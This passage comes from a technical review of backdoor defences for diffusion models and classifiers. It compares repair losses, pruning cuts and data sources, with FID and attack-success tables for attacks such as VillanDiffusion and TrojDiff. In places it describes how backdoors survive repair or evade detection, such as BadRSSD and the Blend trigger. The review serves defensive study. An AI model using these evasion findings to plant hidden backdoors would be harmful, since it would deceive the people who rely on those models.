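The last term doesn't contain f, so the minimum is at f = (m + r)/2, halfway between the two targets. At x_t = 0, f = −0.5. The table gives the exact values for each model.

| Model | Output at x_t = 0 | Output at x_t = 0.71 | Clean loss on the one sample | Clean loss on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises the clean loss on one sample | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
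| Minimises the sum | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Minimises the clean loss on all data (the reference) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No model can have a loss below 0.5 on all data, because that is the variance of the noise given the input. The one-sample model's loss is four times as high. Adding the reference halves the model's error, which divides the squared error by four and so removes three quarters of the loss above 0.5.

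The clean loss has another problem, which appears in the column for the one sample. The ideal model has a loss of 0.5 on the defender's sample, but the one-sample model has a loss of zero. If a defender had repaired the model perfectly and then kept training on the clean loss alone, each update would make it worse.

### How much weight should the reference have?

If the defender multiplies the reference loss by λ, the minimum moves to (m + λr)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the student in the example outputs −0.25 at x_t = 0, and its loss on all data falls to 0.59. With λ = 9, it outputs −0.1 and the loss is 0.515. If the reference were perfect, it would be best to train on the reference loss alone.

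When the reference is imperfect, the best weight λ on matching it depends on how wrong each target is. Suppose the few-sample mean and the reference have average squared errors A and B, and the two errors are unrelated. The student's expected squared error is then (A + λ²B)/(1 + λ)², which is smallest at λ = A/B. The plain sum in Diff-Cleanse (λ = 1) is therefore best when both targets are equally bad. With very few samples, A should be much larger than B, so a heavier weight on the reference should help.

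A larger weight λ also steadies the training. The gradient of the sum contains the same random ε as the gradient of the clean loss, but the reference adds a term that doesn't contain ε and grows with λ.

The argument for weighting the reference loss heavily is even stronger when the reference generated the clean samples, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Real images can correct the reference's errors, but generated images mostly reproduce them, so the clean loss can correct very little. By this reasoning, the reference loss alone should do about as well as the sum of the two losses, or better. Jiang and colleagues compared the sum with the clean loss alone and got a better FID from the sum in every group of models, but that comparison can't show how heavily to weight the reference loss.

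*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two losses but puts an adjustable coefficient on the reference loss. It also adds a third term, with its own adjustable coefficient, that matches the two networks' internal feature maps.

These minima all assume that the student can choose its output for each input independently. But a network uses the same weights for every input, and a short fine-tuning run stops long before the minimum. The formulas therefore show which way a change of weight pushes the model, but they can't predict its final FID.

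### Less noise, or a better average?

The one-sample example shows that the reference's main benefit can't be the steadier target that the variance argument suggests. When the defender has only x = 1, the noised input determines the noise exactly, so the target has no randomness left. The prediction is bad because of which sample the defender happened to get. Another defender with x = −0.5 would train a model that outputs +0.5 at x_t = 0. The average prediction over many such defenders is 0, which is correct, but each defender has only their own sample.

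Bertrand and colleagues found much the same with real images. Even with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in the training set, a noised input points to a single training image except at the highest noise levels. They then removed the noise from the targets by using the exact mean over the same training images, and the resulting models were about as good as before, in some cases slightly better.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a related result for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs approaches its final solution with less random scatter than one that trains on the labels, and the difference grows with the randomness in the labels. But if the teacher learned from the same dataset as the student, both methods end at the same solution, so distillation saves time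 but does not give a better model.

Faster training helps the defender somewhat, because the budget allows only a short run. The larger gain must come from the difference in data. The reference was trained on 50,000 images, while the defender has a few thousand at most, so the reference supplies a mean over images the defender has never had.

This means the reference would contribute less when the defender's clean samples come from its training set than when they come from elsewhere. In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) added noise to training images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and let a large pretrained diffusion model remove it. The model returned the original image at noise levels up to about four fifths of the way to pure noise. On such inputs, the reference's estimate is close to the noise the defender added, so the reference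 loss and the clean loss have nearly the same target. Menon and colleagues' theory also assumes that the teacher and the student use separate samples.

### What the noise contributes

In step 2 of the loop, each image gets a new timestep and new noise each time it is used. Forty passes over 6,000 images give 240,000 different noised inputs, and the unpruned reference model produces a separate output for each. The noise level determines how much of the model's behaviour these outputs specify.

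The table shows this pattern in the one-dimensional example, where the defender has a single sample, x = 1. It gives the range that contains about 95% of the sample's noised versions. The last column is the share of noised inputs from the full dataset that fall inside that range.

| ᾱ_t | Noised versions of x = 1 | Share of all noised inputs in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (almost all noise) | −1.89 to 2.09 | 95% |
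| 0.5 | −0.71 to 2.12 | 74% |
| 0.99 (almost no noise) | 0.79 to 1.19 | 10% |

At high noise, the inputs look alike whatever the original sample was. A student that matches the reference on noised versions of one sample has matched it on nearly everything it will meet. At low noise, the inputs stay close to the sample, and the student gets no guidance about the rest. (In this example the reference is a straight line, so a student that is also a straight line could copy it from any two inputs. A network with millions of weights has no such guarantee.)

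The contrast is sharper with images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and random noise added to all of them nearly always has a length close to √3072, or about 55, times the typical noise in a single number. The noised versions of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. As an example, suppose two images, A and B, are 16 units apart, and the noised input is rescaled so that the image keeps its full size.

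With noise of size 10 (ᾱ_t of about 0.01), a noised version of B is about 554 units from both A and B. It therefore lies in A's shell too, and training on A covers it. With noise of size 0.1 (ᾱ_t of about 0.99), it is about 5.5 units from B but 17 from A. This puts it well outside A's shell, so training on A does not cover it.

Dodson and colleagues measured this coverage for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as the share of noised unseen images that fall inside the shells. It was high at large noise levels and low at small ones, with a sharp change in between. They also prove that once the shells no longer overlap, infinitely many functions minimise the loss on them. The clean samples then don't determine what the model does outside the shells, and adding the reference loss on the same inputs doesn't determine it either.

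Sampling depends on what the model does outside the shells. Song and colleagues tracked the same ImageNet model as it generated new images and found that its path left the shells after the first few steps, even though the training set was huge. What a repaired model does there depends largely on its starting weights. A pruned model that keeps 98% or 99% of its channels probably starts close to the unpruned model, which is another reason to prune only a little.

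Thin coverage at low noise may matter less than it seems to. Dodson and colleagues suggest that, when little noise is left, each output pixel depends mainly on a small surrounding patch of the image. Six thousand images contain millions of patches, so they can still provide many training examples for fine detail. This is a hypothesis, with some support from earlier measurements of how much of the image a denoiser uses.

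The clean loss is most dangerous at the middle noise levels. There, the few-sample target still covers most of the inputs that matter and already points to individual training images. Dodson and colleagues tested this by swapping their two models partway through sampling. When the model trained on 50,000 images took over only the middle noise levels, from about ᾱ_t = 0.014 to 0.98, the other model's memorisation rate fell from 92.2% to zero. The reverse swap raised the rate from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at the high or low end changed almost nothing.

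In another test, Dodson and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 pictures of cars and left out part of the middle range. Memorisation fell from 78.8% to 0.7%, and FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35.

These tests involved neither pruning nor a reference model, but they suggest that the repair could drop the clean loss at middle noise levels and keep the reference loss there. Diff-Cleanse uses the same sum of the two losses at every timestep.

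### The student inherits the reference's errors

A student that matches the reference perfectly also matches its mistakes. Menon and colleagues put this into a bound. They compare the student's training loss with its true expected loss, and show that the average squared gap is at most

variance / N + a constant × (average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²

where N is the number of samples. More samples shrink the variance term. They do nothing to the teacher's error, which remains as a fixed bias however many inputs the defender matches. When N is small, the reduction in variance can easily be worth the bias. With plenty of real data, the reference would start to hold the student back.

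A model with good overall scores isn't necessarily a good one to copy. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of 8 to 56 layers and used each as the teacher of an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers classified more accurately, but their probability estimates got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. For a diffusion model, the equivalent of the quality of these probability estimates is the accuracy of its noise estimates at each noise level, which a single FID score doesn't measure.

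Those estimates are least reliable at low noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained two models on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity faces and compared the directions in which they would change the same noised image. The directions were nearly the same at high noise, but at the lowest noise level their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was only 0.55. Even with 100,000 training faces, how a model changes an almost clean image depends partly on which faces were used.

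Pavlova and Wei also found that when the added noise was very slight, the models moved images further from the clean originals. At these noise levels, a pruned model trained to match the unpruned one copies some arbitrary detail, and the defender's inputs also cover these levels least. Training directly on the few clean images has drawbacks too, because a model that they trained on only 100 faces restored those faces almost perfectly but did worse than the larger models on new ones.

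The student can inherit whole abilities from the reference as well as small errors. Shirkavand and colleagues pruned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and retrained it with the clean and reference losses together. The repaired model could still generate images in the styles of particular artists, even when the retraining data contained no such images. This is usually desirable, because the reference is meant to make up for missing data. However, the student could also inherit a backdoor, although a defender compares the two models only on inputs without a trigger.

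### The same idea for classifiers

A classifier outputs a score z_k for each class k, and a squared difference between noise estimates has no direct meaning there. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, turn the scores into probabilities and compare those. With a temperature T, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the suspect model's probabilities p to the student's probabilities q:

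Σ_k p_k·log(p_k/q_k)

The matching loss is zero when the two models' outputs agree and grows as they diverge. Instead of pruning, Pang and colleagues copy the suspect model, reset a share of the copy's weights to random values, mostly in the deeper layers, and train the copy to match the original's outputs on clean images. Their loss doesn't use true labels, so the images can be unlabelled.

The temperature matters because much of the teacher's information is in the smaller probabilities. At T = 1, an overconfident teacher's outputs give almost the same information as a plain label. Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer classifier into a 14-layer one at temperatures from 1 to 5. The teacher's probabilities were most accurate at T = 2, but the student did best at T = 3, and its accuracy fell quickly at higher temperatures.

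The two reference losses are closely related. In the basic diffusion sampler, both models draw the next image from Gaussians with the same variance but different means. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, and the distance between the means is a fixed multiple of the difference between the noise estimates. So for a given timestep, the reference loss in Diff-Cleanse is a constant times the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next image.

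A defender can get many comparisons from each clean image more easily with a diffusion model than with a classifier. A classifier gives one set of probabilities per image, so getting more comparisons requires cropping, distorting or otherwise altering the image. A diffusion model normally takes noised images as input, and the defender can make as many of these as the compute budget allows.

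## How much utility does the reference recover?

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models with the clean loss alone and with the sum of the clean loss and the reference loss. Averaged over eight groups of models, FID ended 5.3 points worse than before the repair with the clean loss alone and 3.4 points worse with the sum. Adding the reference loss therefore reduced the damage to FID by about a third. The attack success rate fell by the same amount in both cases.

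### Comparing the two losses

The backdoored models cover a wide range of attacks. For the Chou attack and VillanDiffusion, Jiang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training images from 10% to 90% and the trigger size from 8 × 8 to 18 × 18 pixels. TrojDiff's targets were a picture of Mickey Mouse, a class from the training data (such as horses) and a class from outside it (the handwritten digit 7). Most of the models are DDPMs. VillanDiffusion also attacks two related designs: NCSN, which estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable, and latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image.

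Fine-tuning ran for 40 passes over the training images in every group. The CIFAR-10 models and the models of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces used here at 64 × 64 pixels, trained on 6,000 generated images. Models of CelebA-HQ, the 256 × 256 version, trained on 3,000. Larger images required smaller batches, so the number of updates rose from about 1,900 for CIFAR-10 to 4,800 for CelebA and 7,500 for CelebA-HQ. Each FID is computed from 10,000 images, and averaged over samplers for attacks that work with several.

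| Attack and models | ΔFID, clean loss | ΔFID, sum | Damage removed by the reference | Change in ASR, either loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou attack, CIFAR-10 | 5.81 | 3.96 | 32% | −1.00 |
| Chou attack, CelebA-HQ | 5.72 | 4.13 | 28% | −1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 2.62 | 1.89 | 28% | −0.98 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CelebA-HQ | 4.64 | 2.97 | 36% | −0.94 |
| VillanDiffusion, NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 6.25 | 4.17 | 33% | −0.96 |
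| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 5.41 | 3.03 | 44% | −0.96 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10 | 5.39 | 3.15 | 42% | −0.91 |
| TrojDiff, CelebA | 6.34 | 3.90 | 38% | −0.82 |
| Average | 5.27 | 3.40 | 35% | −0.95 |

The sum did better in all eight groups. If the reference made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 256. The benefit averages 36% in the three CelebA-HQ groups and 34% in the four CIFAR-10 groups, which had twice as many images, so it does not clearly depend on the number of images. A reference should help more when samples are scarcer, but these groups are a poor test of that because they also differ in image size and number of updates.

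The percentages give the reference's benefit as a share of the damage that remains after clean-loss fine-tuning. They do not show how much of the total pruning damage the whole repair recovers. Calculating that would require each model's FID right after pruning, which Jiang and colleagues do not tabulate.

They also list changes in FID without the starting values, so it is hard to judge how large a change of 3.4 points is. For *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained similar CIFAR-10 generators with 10% of the data poisoned and measured an FID of 18.2 after the Chou attack and 13.5 after VillanDiffusion. If the repaired models started from similar values, the remaining damage would be about a fifth of the starting FID for the Chou attack and a seventh for VillanDiffusion.

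### Weak points of the comparison

Jiang and colleagues ran the defence once on each model and argue that the number of models makes up for the lack of repeats. That is reasonable for the defence as a whole, but the loss comparison uses only some of the models from each attack, and they do not say how many.

The choice of models affects the results. In a separate comparison of pruning methods, average ΔFIDs for the same groups and the same summed loss differ from those above by up to one point. Individual models also vary, and one ordinary backdoored CIFAR-10 model in the test of adaptive attackers was only 2.24 points worse after the repair. Each model in the loss comparison probably went through both repairs. If so, an unusual selection would shift both columns and leave the gap between them mostly unchanged. The gap of 0.73 for VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10 is still too small to support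 much of a conclusion.

The comparison also gives the summed loss about a third more compute, because computing that loss requires running the reference. With the same compute, a clean-loss run could make 53 passes instead of 40. The extra passes might close some of the gap, but they might also increase overfitting on a small sample.

The two experiments that would help a defender most are missing. One would repair the model with the reference loss alone, which might do as well as the summed loss when the training images are generated. The other would vary the number of images. A defender who generates images can always make more, so the 6,000 used here is a limit on compute rather than data. The results don't cover a defender who has a hundred real photographs and can't trust the compromised model to generate more.

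### How much depends on the cut

The less damage pruning does, the less there is to repair. Jiang and colleagues compared how their method, Diff-Cleanse, and the compression method Diff-Pruning choose which channels to remove. For each method they used the smallest cut that removed the backdoor, so the attack success rates match by design. Diff-Pruning had to remove 13% of the channels in each layer of DDPM and NCSN models trained on CIFAR-10, 7% in DDPMs trained on faces, and 5% in latent diffusion models. Diff-Cleanse removed 1% to 2% in all of these models.

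| Attack and models | ΔFID, Diff-Pruning | ΔFID, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Chou attack, CIFAR-10 | 8.37 | 3.50 |
| Chou attack, CelebA-HQ | 8.03 | 3.14 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CelebA-HQ | 6.82 | 3.99 |
| VillanDiffusion, NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 7.89 | 3.62 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| TrojDiff, DDPM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 6.44 | 4.05 |
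| TrojDiff, DDIM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 8.49 | 2.84 |
| TrojDiff, DDPM sampler, CelebA | 5.51 | 3.16 |
| TrojDiff, DDIM sampler, CelebA | 7.02 | 3.95 |
| Average | 6.94 | 3.48 |

Diff-Pruning left about twice as much damage, but some of that may come from the fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues don't state which loss they used to fine-tune the models pruned with Diff-Pruning.

Across the eight groups that appear in both tables, damage averages 7.2 points for Diff-Pruning, 5.3 for the Diff-Cleanse cut with the clean loss, and 3.4 for the Diff-Cleanse cut with the sum. If Diff-Pruning used the clean loss, the better cut and the reference each save about 1.9 points. If it used the sum, the better cut explains the whole difference between the methods. On these figures, a defender gains at least as much from finding the right channels as from adding the reference.

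The share of channels pruned poorly predicts the damage when the models differ. After the Chou attack, Diff-Pruning removed nearly twice as large a share of channels from the CIFAR-10 models as from the CelebA-HQ models, but the two groups ended within 0.4 points of each other.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one seems to have independently rerun the loss comparison. Lin and colleagues describe Diff-Cleanse in their survey of earlier work but do not test it. Their benchmark implements four other defences. Two of these, Elijah and TERD, apply to the same kind of generator as Diff-Cleanse. Elijah reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the model to treat triggered noise like clean noise, while TERD uses a reconstructed trigger to detect backdoors. The other two, T2IShield and Textual Perturbations, protect text-to-image models.

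A later paper, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), also compares its trigger search with those of Elijah and TERD. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues list Diff-Cleanse among earlier defences and write that pruning, model editing and retraining substantially lower image quality. They cite another paper for this claim, so it isn't a new measurement of Diff-Cleanse.

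A newer attack suggests that the cut may not always stay small. *BadRSSD* (2026) plants a backdoor that Elijah detected in only 5% to 18% of cases, and Elijah's repair lowered the attack success rate by at most three percentage points. According to the paper, the backdoor is spread over many timesteps and many parts of the network, so pruning a few neurons cannot remove it. Diff-Cleanse might fail to detect such a backdoor. If it did detect one, it would probably have to cut much more than 2% of the channels, leaving far more for the reference to restore.

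### Repair after a much larger cut

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Diffusion Pruning and Step Distillation with Teacher-Aligned Repair*, removed 20% or 30% of a diffusion model's weights and used the unpruned original to repair the rest. Their aim was to compress models that had no backdoor, and the final product is a smaller network that generates an image in one pass instead of many.

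The original, EDM2-XS, generates 512 × 512 pictures of a requested ImageNet class. It has 125 million weights and runs 63 times for each picture. An encoder first compresses each training picture into a smaller array called a latent, and the model adds noise to and removes it from this latent.

Ying and colleagues prune whole blocks of layers. They remove one block at a time, measure how much further this moves the output from the original model's output on 64 noised images, and then delete the blocks whose removal changes the output least. The 30% cut removes six blocks, all from the two coarsest of the network's four resolutions.

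The repair loss is

‖G(z + σε, σ, y) − T(z + σε, σ, y)‖²

where z is the latent of a real training image, ε is Gaussian noise, y is the class label, T is the frozen original and G is the pruned model. The noise size σ is always 2.5 in the ImageNet runs. In the notation used for Diff-Cleanse, this corresponds to an ᾱ_t of about 0.14, which gives the image a weight of 0.37 and the noise a weight of 0.93.

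G and T both output a denoised latent, which is the input minus σ times the estimated noise, instead of the noise estimate itself. Since they receive the same input, their outputs differ by σ times the difference between their noise estimates. The repair loss is therefore the Diff-Cleanse reference loss at a single noise level, multiplied by σ² = 2.5² = 6.25. This stage has no clean loss, so it is the reference-only repair that is missing from the Diff-Cleanse experiments.

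The repaired model then goes through one-step distillation with an existing method, SiDA. In outline, each round works like this:

1. The pruned model turns random noise into a latent in a single run.
2. The method adds fresh noise to that latent.
3. The frozen original and a helper network each denoise the result. The helper trains on the pruned model's own outputs, so it learns what those look like.
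4. Where the original and the helper disagree, the pruned model's pictures differ from the ones the original would make. An update to the pruned model reduces the disagreement.
5. After a warm-up period, the helper also learns to tell generated latents from real ones, and the pruned model learns to fool it.

Ying and colleagues then changed parts of this procedure and measured the final FID.

| Change to the procedure | FID |
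|---|---|
| None | 3.16 |
| No repair before distillation | 112.56 |
| Only a limited repair | 17.23 |
| Several noise levels for choosing blocks and for the repair | 8.96 |
| A different score for choosing blocks | 8.16 |
| Greedy choice of blocks | 5.86 |
| Exhaustive search for blocks | 6.06 |
| Pruning channels instead of blocks, with widths that suit the attention layers | 9.42 |
| Pruning channels without regard to the attention layers | 41.85 |

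Without the repair, the samples collapsed early in training and the model never produced usable pictures. After a 30% cut, its FID was 112.56, compared with 4.26 for the repaired model of the same size. This is the fairest comparison because Ying and colleagues do not give the size of the cut behind the 3.16. The result for a limited repair lies in between, as one would expect if the amount of matching matters, but they don't define "limited", so the result doesn't show how much matching is enough.

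The paper's explanation is that SiDA learns from the original model's responses to the pruned model's outputs, so if those outputs are too far from anything the original would produce, the responses give no useful direction for training. The paper expresses this as an upper bound on the gradient's size that grows with the mismatch between the two models. The bound is an assumption, and a limit on the gradient's size doesn't show whether it points the right way. The collapse without repair is better evidence for the explanation than the bound is.

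The smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret. An exhaustive search ought to find a set of blocks at least as good as the one found by a simple ranking, yet its final FID was almost twice as high. Either the score used to choose blocks is a weak predictor of final quality, or the results vary a lot between runs. Ying and colleagues report no repeated runs that could distinguish these explanations.

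The same doubt applies to the FID of 8.96 obtained with several noise levels, and that test changed the choice of blocks as well as the repair. Even if the effect is real, it may not hold for a defender. A one-step generator starts from noise of size 2.5 and never runs at a lower level, so a repair that also covers lower levels is partly fitted to inputs the final model won't see. A defender wants to keep a model that runs at every noise level, and one that matched the original only at high noise could still fail in the later sampling steps.

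### How much the later distillation contributes

The abstract's main result is that FID improved from 3.53 for the original to 3.12 for the model with 20% of its weights removed. The repair can't have caused that improvement, because a perfect repair would only reproduce the original, and the original needs 63 runs to reach 3.53. In a single run from heavy noise, a denoiser trained on squared error outputs a blurry average of many possible pictures.

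The improvement comes from SiDA. Applying SiDA to the unpruned EDM2-XS gives an FID of 2.23 in one run, 1.30 points better than the original. Compared with this unpruned SiDA model, the final model is 0.89 points worse with a 20% cut and 2.03 points worse with a 30% cut. Pruning therefore still reduces quality after repair and distillation, but at the 20% cut, distillation improves FID by more than pruning worsens it.

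The repair seems necessary for this result, but its own contribution to quality is unknown because Ying and colleagues give no FID for the repaired model before distillation. They call the repair short but don't give the number of updates for ImageNet.

Both stages also use real training images, which a defender with few clean samples doesn't have. The repair stage adds noise to them, and the distillation stage uses them to train its detector of generated latents. Ying and colleagues list the need for real images or representative latents as a limitation.

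A second test, on CIFAR-10, used another one-step method, Diff-Instruct. The original model has 56 million weights and reaches an FID of 1.97 in 35 runs. Diff-Instruct without pruning reaches 4.53 in one run. With 34% of the weights removed and a repair before distillation, it reaches 5.32, which is 0.79 points worse. This repair did use varied noise levels. Its 12,000 updates with 16 images each used 192,000 noised inputs, somewhat fewer than the 240,000 in a Diff-Cleanse repair on the same dataset. The test didn't include a pruned model distilled without the repair, so it can't confirm that the repair was needed.

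### Where the remaining damage may come from

Given the CIFAR-10 result, the pruned network's size is unlikely to explain the 3.4 points of damage that Diff-Cleanse leaves. Removing 2% of the channels in every layer removes about 4% of the weights, since most weights connect one channel to another. Ying and colleagues removed eight times as much and lost less than a point. In their table of published results, cutting the DDIM sampler from 50 steps to 10 raises FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.67 to 8.23, which is about as much damage as an average Diff-Cleanse repair leaves.

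The comparison is loose because Ying and colleagues had all 50,000 training images, a long distillation stage and the freedom to remove the parts that mattered least, while a defender has to remove the parts that carry the backdoor. Still, a network that keeps 96% of its weights should be able to do nearly everything the original could, so longer training on more images would probably recover more utility.

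Some of the damage may come from the fine-tuning itself. Forty passes over 6,000 generated images could lower the quality of even an unpruned model, especially under the clean loss. Jiang and colleagues do not report a simple control for this, which would be to fine-tune the unpruned model in the same way and measure its FID. With the reference loss alone, the unpruned model would start with a loss of exactly zero, so the loss would not drive any change.

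*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026) offers indirect evidence, because its defence does not prune. It trains the whole backdoored model to match a frozen copy of itself on clean noise. It also trains the model to respond to noise containing a reconstructed trigger the way the copy responds to the same noise without the trigger. The average FID rose by only 0.03, and the attack success rate fell to about 2%.

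These figures warrant some caution. The paper compares its method with Elijah and direct fine-tuning, but not with Diff-Cleanse. It reports an FID advantage of 0.12 over direct fine-tuning in one place, but the final scores it lists differ by 0.33. The repair also lasts only 20 iterations, so the near-zero change in FID could be due to the absence of pruning or to how little training the model received.

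## Which inputs should the two models be compared on?

The unpruned model provides a target for any input, so the defender can compare the two models on unlabelled or even artificial images. A diffusion model never needed labels, since its clean loss uses only the added noise, but it does need images. For a classifier, removing the need for labels lets the defender use almost any collection of images. The choice of images affects how much clean behaviour the repair recovers and can determine whether the backdoor remains.

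### Real or generated images

Each Diff-Cleanse repair used 3,000 to 6,000 images generated by the suspect model itself, which is more than "few samples" suggests. For CIFAR-10, the number of images was 12% of the training set's size, far more than the 2 to 100 images per class in Dunnett and colleagues' tests of classifiers.

Jiang and colleagues compared real and generated images on two backdoored models, one attacked with VillanDiffusion, using a stop sign as the trigger, and the other with TrojDiff, using Mickey Mouse as the target. They report no significant difference and say that both kinds of data restored clean utility. However, they show these results only as charts and ran each repair once, so "significant" has no statistical meaning here. Two models are also weak evidence for the claim that the defence needs no real data.

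The result is still plausible, because changing the images changes only the inputs on which the two models are compared, and the reference still supplies the targets. Generated images may even suit the reference better. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026) points out that noised real images often come from a different dataset than the teacher's training data, and that later fine-tuning of the teacher increases the mismatch. A defender who repairs one hospital's model with another hospital's scans would face this mismatch. *DKDM* (2024) goes beyond repair and trains new diffusion models from random weights, using only synthetic data generated by the teacher.

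The drawback of generated images is that they contain only what the suspect model tends to produce. Suppose one kind of face makes up 1% of the training set and the model produces it half as often as it should. A sample of 6,000 generated images then has about 30 of these faces instead of 60, so they count half as much in the repair. If the model never produces them, the two models are not compared on them at all. A defender who knows which faces are too rare in the sample can generate extra images and keep the ones that show those faces.

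### Using the suspect model in place of labels

Pang and colleagues repair classifiers without labels by resetting some of the weights at random and then matching the original's outputs. In a ResNet-18, they reset 1% of the weights in the first layer and the first two blocks, 3%, 9% and 27% in the next three pairs of blocks, and 10% in the final layer. This resets about a fifth of the network's weights because the late blocks are the largest.

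They chose the rising pattern after plotting the features of a BadNets model. Overwriting early layers scrambled the clean classes but left the trigger's link to the target class in place, while overwriting late layers kept the classes and weakened the link. The exact pattern seems to matter little unless most of the overwriting is in early layers. The rising pattern gave 91.6% accuracy and an ASR of 3.7%, and overwriting the same share of every layer gave 91.4% and 3.9%. The reverse pattern, which overwrites early layers most, gave only 86.3% accuracy.

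The main test used 2,500 unlabelled images, held out from the original test set, and 100 passes with random crops and flips. It covered six attacks, with 14 backdoored models for each. The competing methods got the same number of images, but with labels. One of them, mode connectivity repair (MCR), finds a path of low loss between the suspect model and a fine-tuned copy, and uses a model partway along that path. All figures are averages in percent.

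| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0 | 21.3 | 99.8 | 54.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.3 | 22.6 | 99.7 | 51.8 |
| MCR | 87.7 | 3.0 | 99.7 | 27.2 |
| ANP | 90.1 | 1.6 | 95.8 | 16.3 |
| NAD | 91.8 | 11.3 | 99.8 | 31.8 |
| I-BAU | 91.2 | 10.5 | 99.8 | 5.3 |
| Matching, 2,500 unlabelled images | 91.6 | 3.7 | 97.1 | 0.5 |
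| Matching, 5,000 unlabelled images | 92.1 | 4.9 | 98.2 | 1.3 |

On CIFAR-10, only MCR and ANP left less of the backdoor than matching did, and both lost more accuracy. On the traffic signs, matching removed the backdoor best, but five of the six methods that used labels finished almost two points more accurate than the original model, and matching did not. The labels on held-out signs probably corrected some of the original model's mistakes, which matching copies.

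Doubling the number of images improved accuracy but slightly raised the ASR, mostly because of one attack on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of WaNet rose from 9.9% to 16.7%. On GTSRB, the ASR of SIG, which adds wavy stripes to the image, rose from 1.6% to 6.3%.

Matching did less well in two further tests. On ten ImageNet classes and four attacks, the ASR was 2.4% after matching and 1.7% after ordinary fine-tuning with labels, so matching had no advantage in removing the backdoor, though its accuracy was higher (78.9% against 77.1%). When BadNets poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images instead of 10%, the ASR after matching rose from 3.0% to 19.3%, while NAD and I-BAU left 2% or less. Pang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning biases the whole model towards the attacker's class, and that the student copies this bias.

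### Images from another source

Pang and colleagues also repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers with images from other collections. The larger ImageNet selection in the table has 20 images from each of 1,000 classes.

| Unlabelled images | Number | Accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Worst attack (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 91.6 | 3.7 | WaNet (9.9) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,500 | 91.1 | 15.3 | Blend (61.8) |
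| Larger ImageNet selection | 20,000 | 92.0 | 9.7 | WaNet (22.6) |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 2,500 | 82.6 | 18.0 | WaNet (83.9) |

Varied photographs preserved accuracy almost as well as CIFAR-10 images did, even though many show things outside the ten classes. Using images of traffic signs, which are much less varied, reduced accuracy by nine points.

In each case, one attack accounts for most of the rise in ASR. Without Blend, the average ASR for Tiny ImageNet is 6.0%, and without WaNet the average for traffic signs is 4.8%. Blend's trigger in these tests is a faint layer of random noise, and Pang and colleagues suspect that some web photographs contain similar noise. In support of this, adding more foreign photographs raised the ASR of Blend, SIG and WaNet. When they kept the total at 2,000 images and drew them from more classes, the ASR tended to fall and accuracy hardly changed.

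The Blend failure is dangerous because a defender wouldn't notice it. The models repaired with Tiny ImageNet had 92.9% accuracy on clean images, and the attack still succeeded 62% of the time.

Changing the source of the data lowers accuracy more when the repair trains on labels. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers attacked with BadNets, using 2,500 labelled images from different sources. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack success rate was below 4% in every case.

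| Labelled images | Fine-tuning | ANP | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 88.2 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 87.6 |
| Synthetic, from a separate generator | 86.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 76.4 | 82.7 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning did 12 points worse when ImageNet photographs replaced the held-out images. Pang and colleagues' matching did only half a point worse after a similar replacement. The two papers use different networks, attacks and image selections, so the gap can't be measured precisely from these results, but there is a good reason for it. Training on labels forces the model to fit the foreign images, whereas matching trains it to reproduce the original's outputs on them, so a pruned model that still behaves like the original has little to change. *PASER* (2025) gives much the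 same reason for repairing pruned language models by distillation, which it says makes irrelevant or conflicting samples less misleading.

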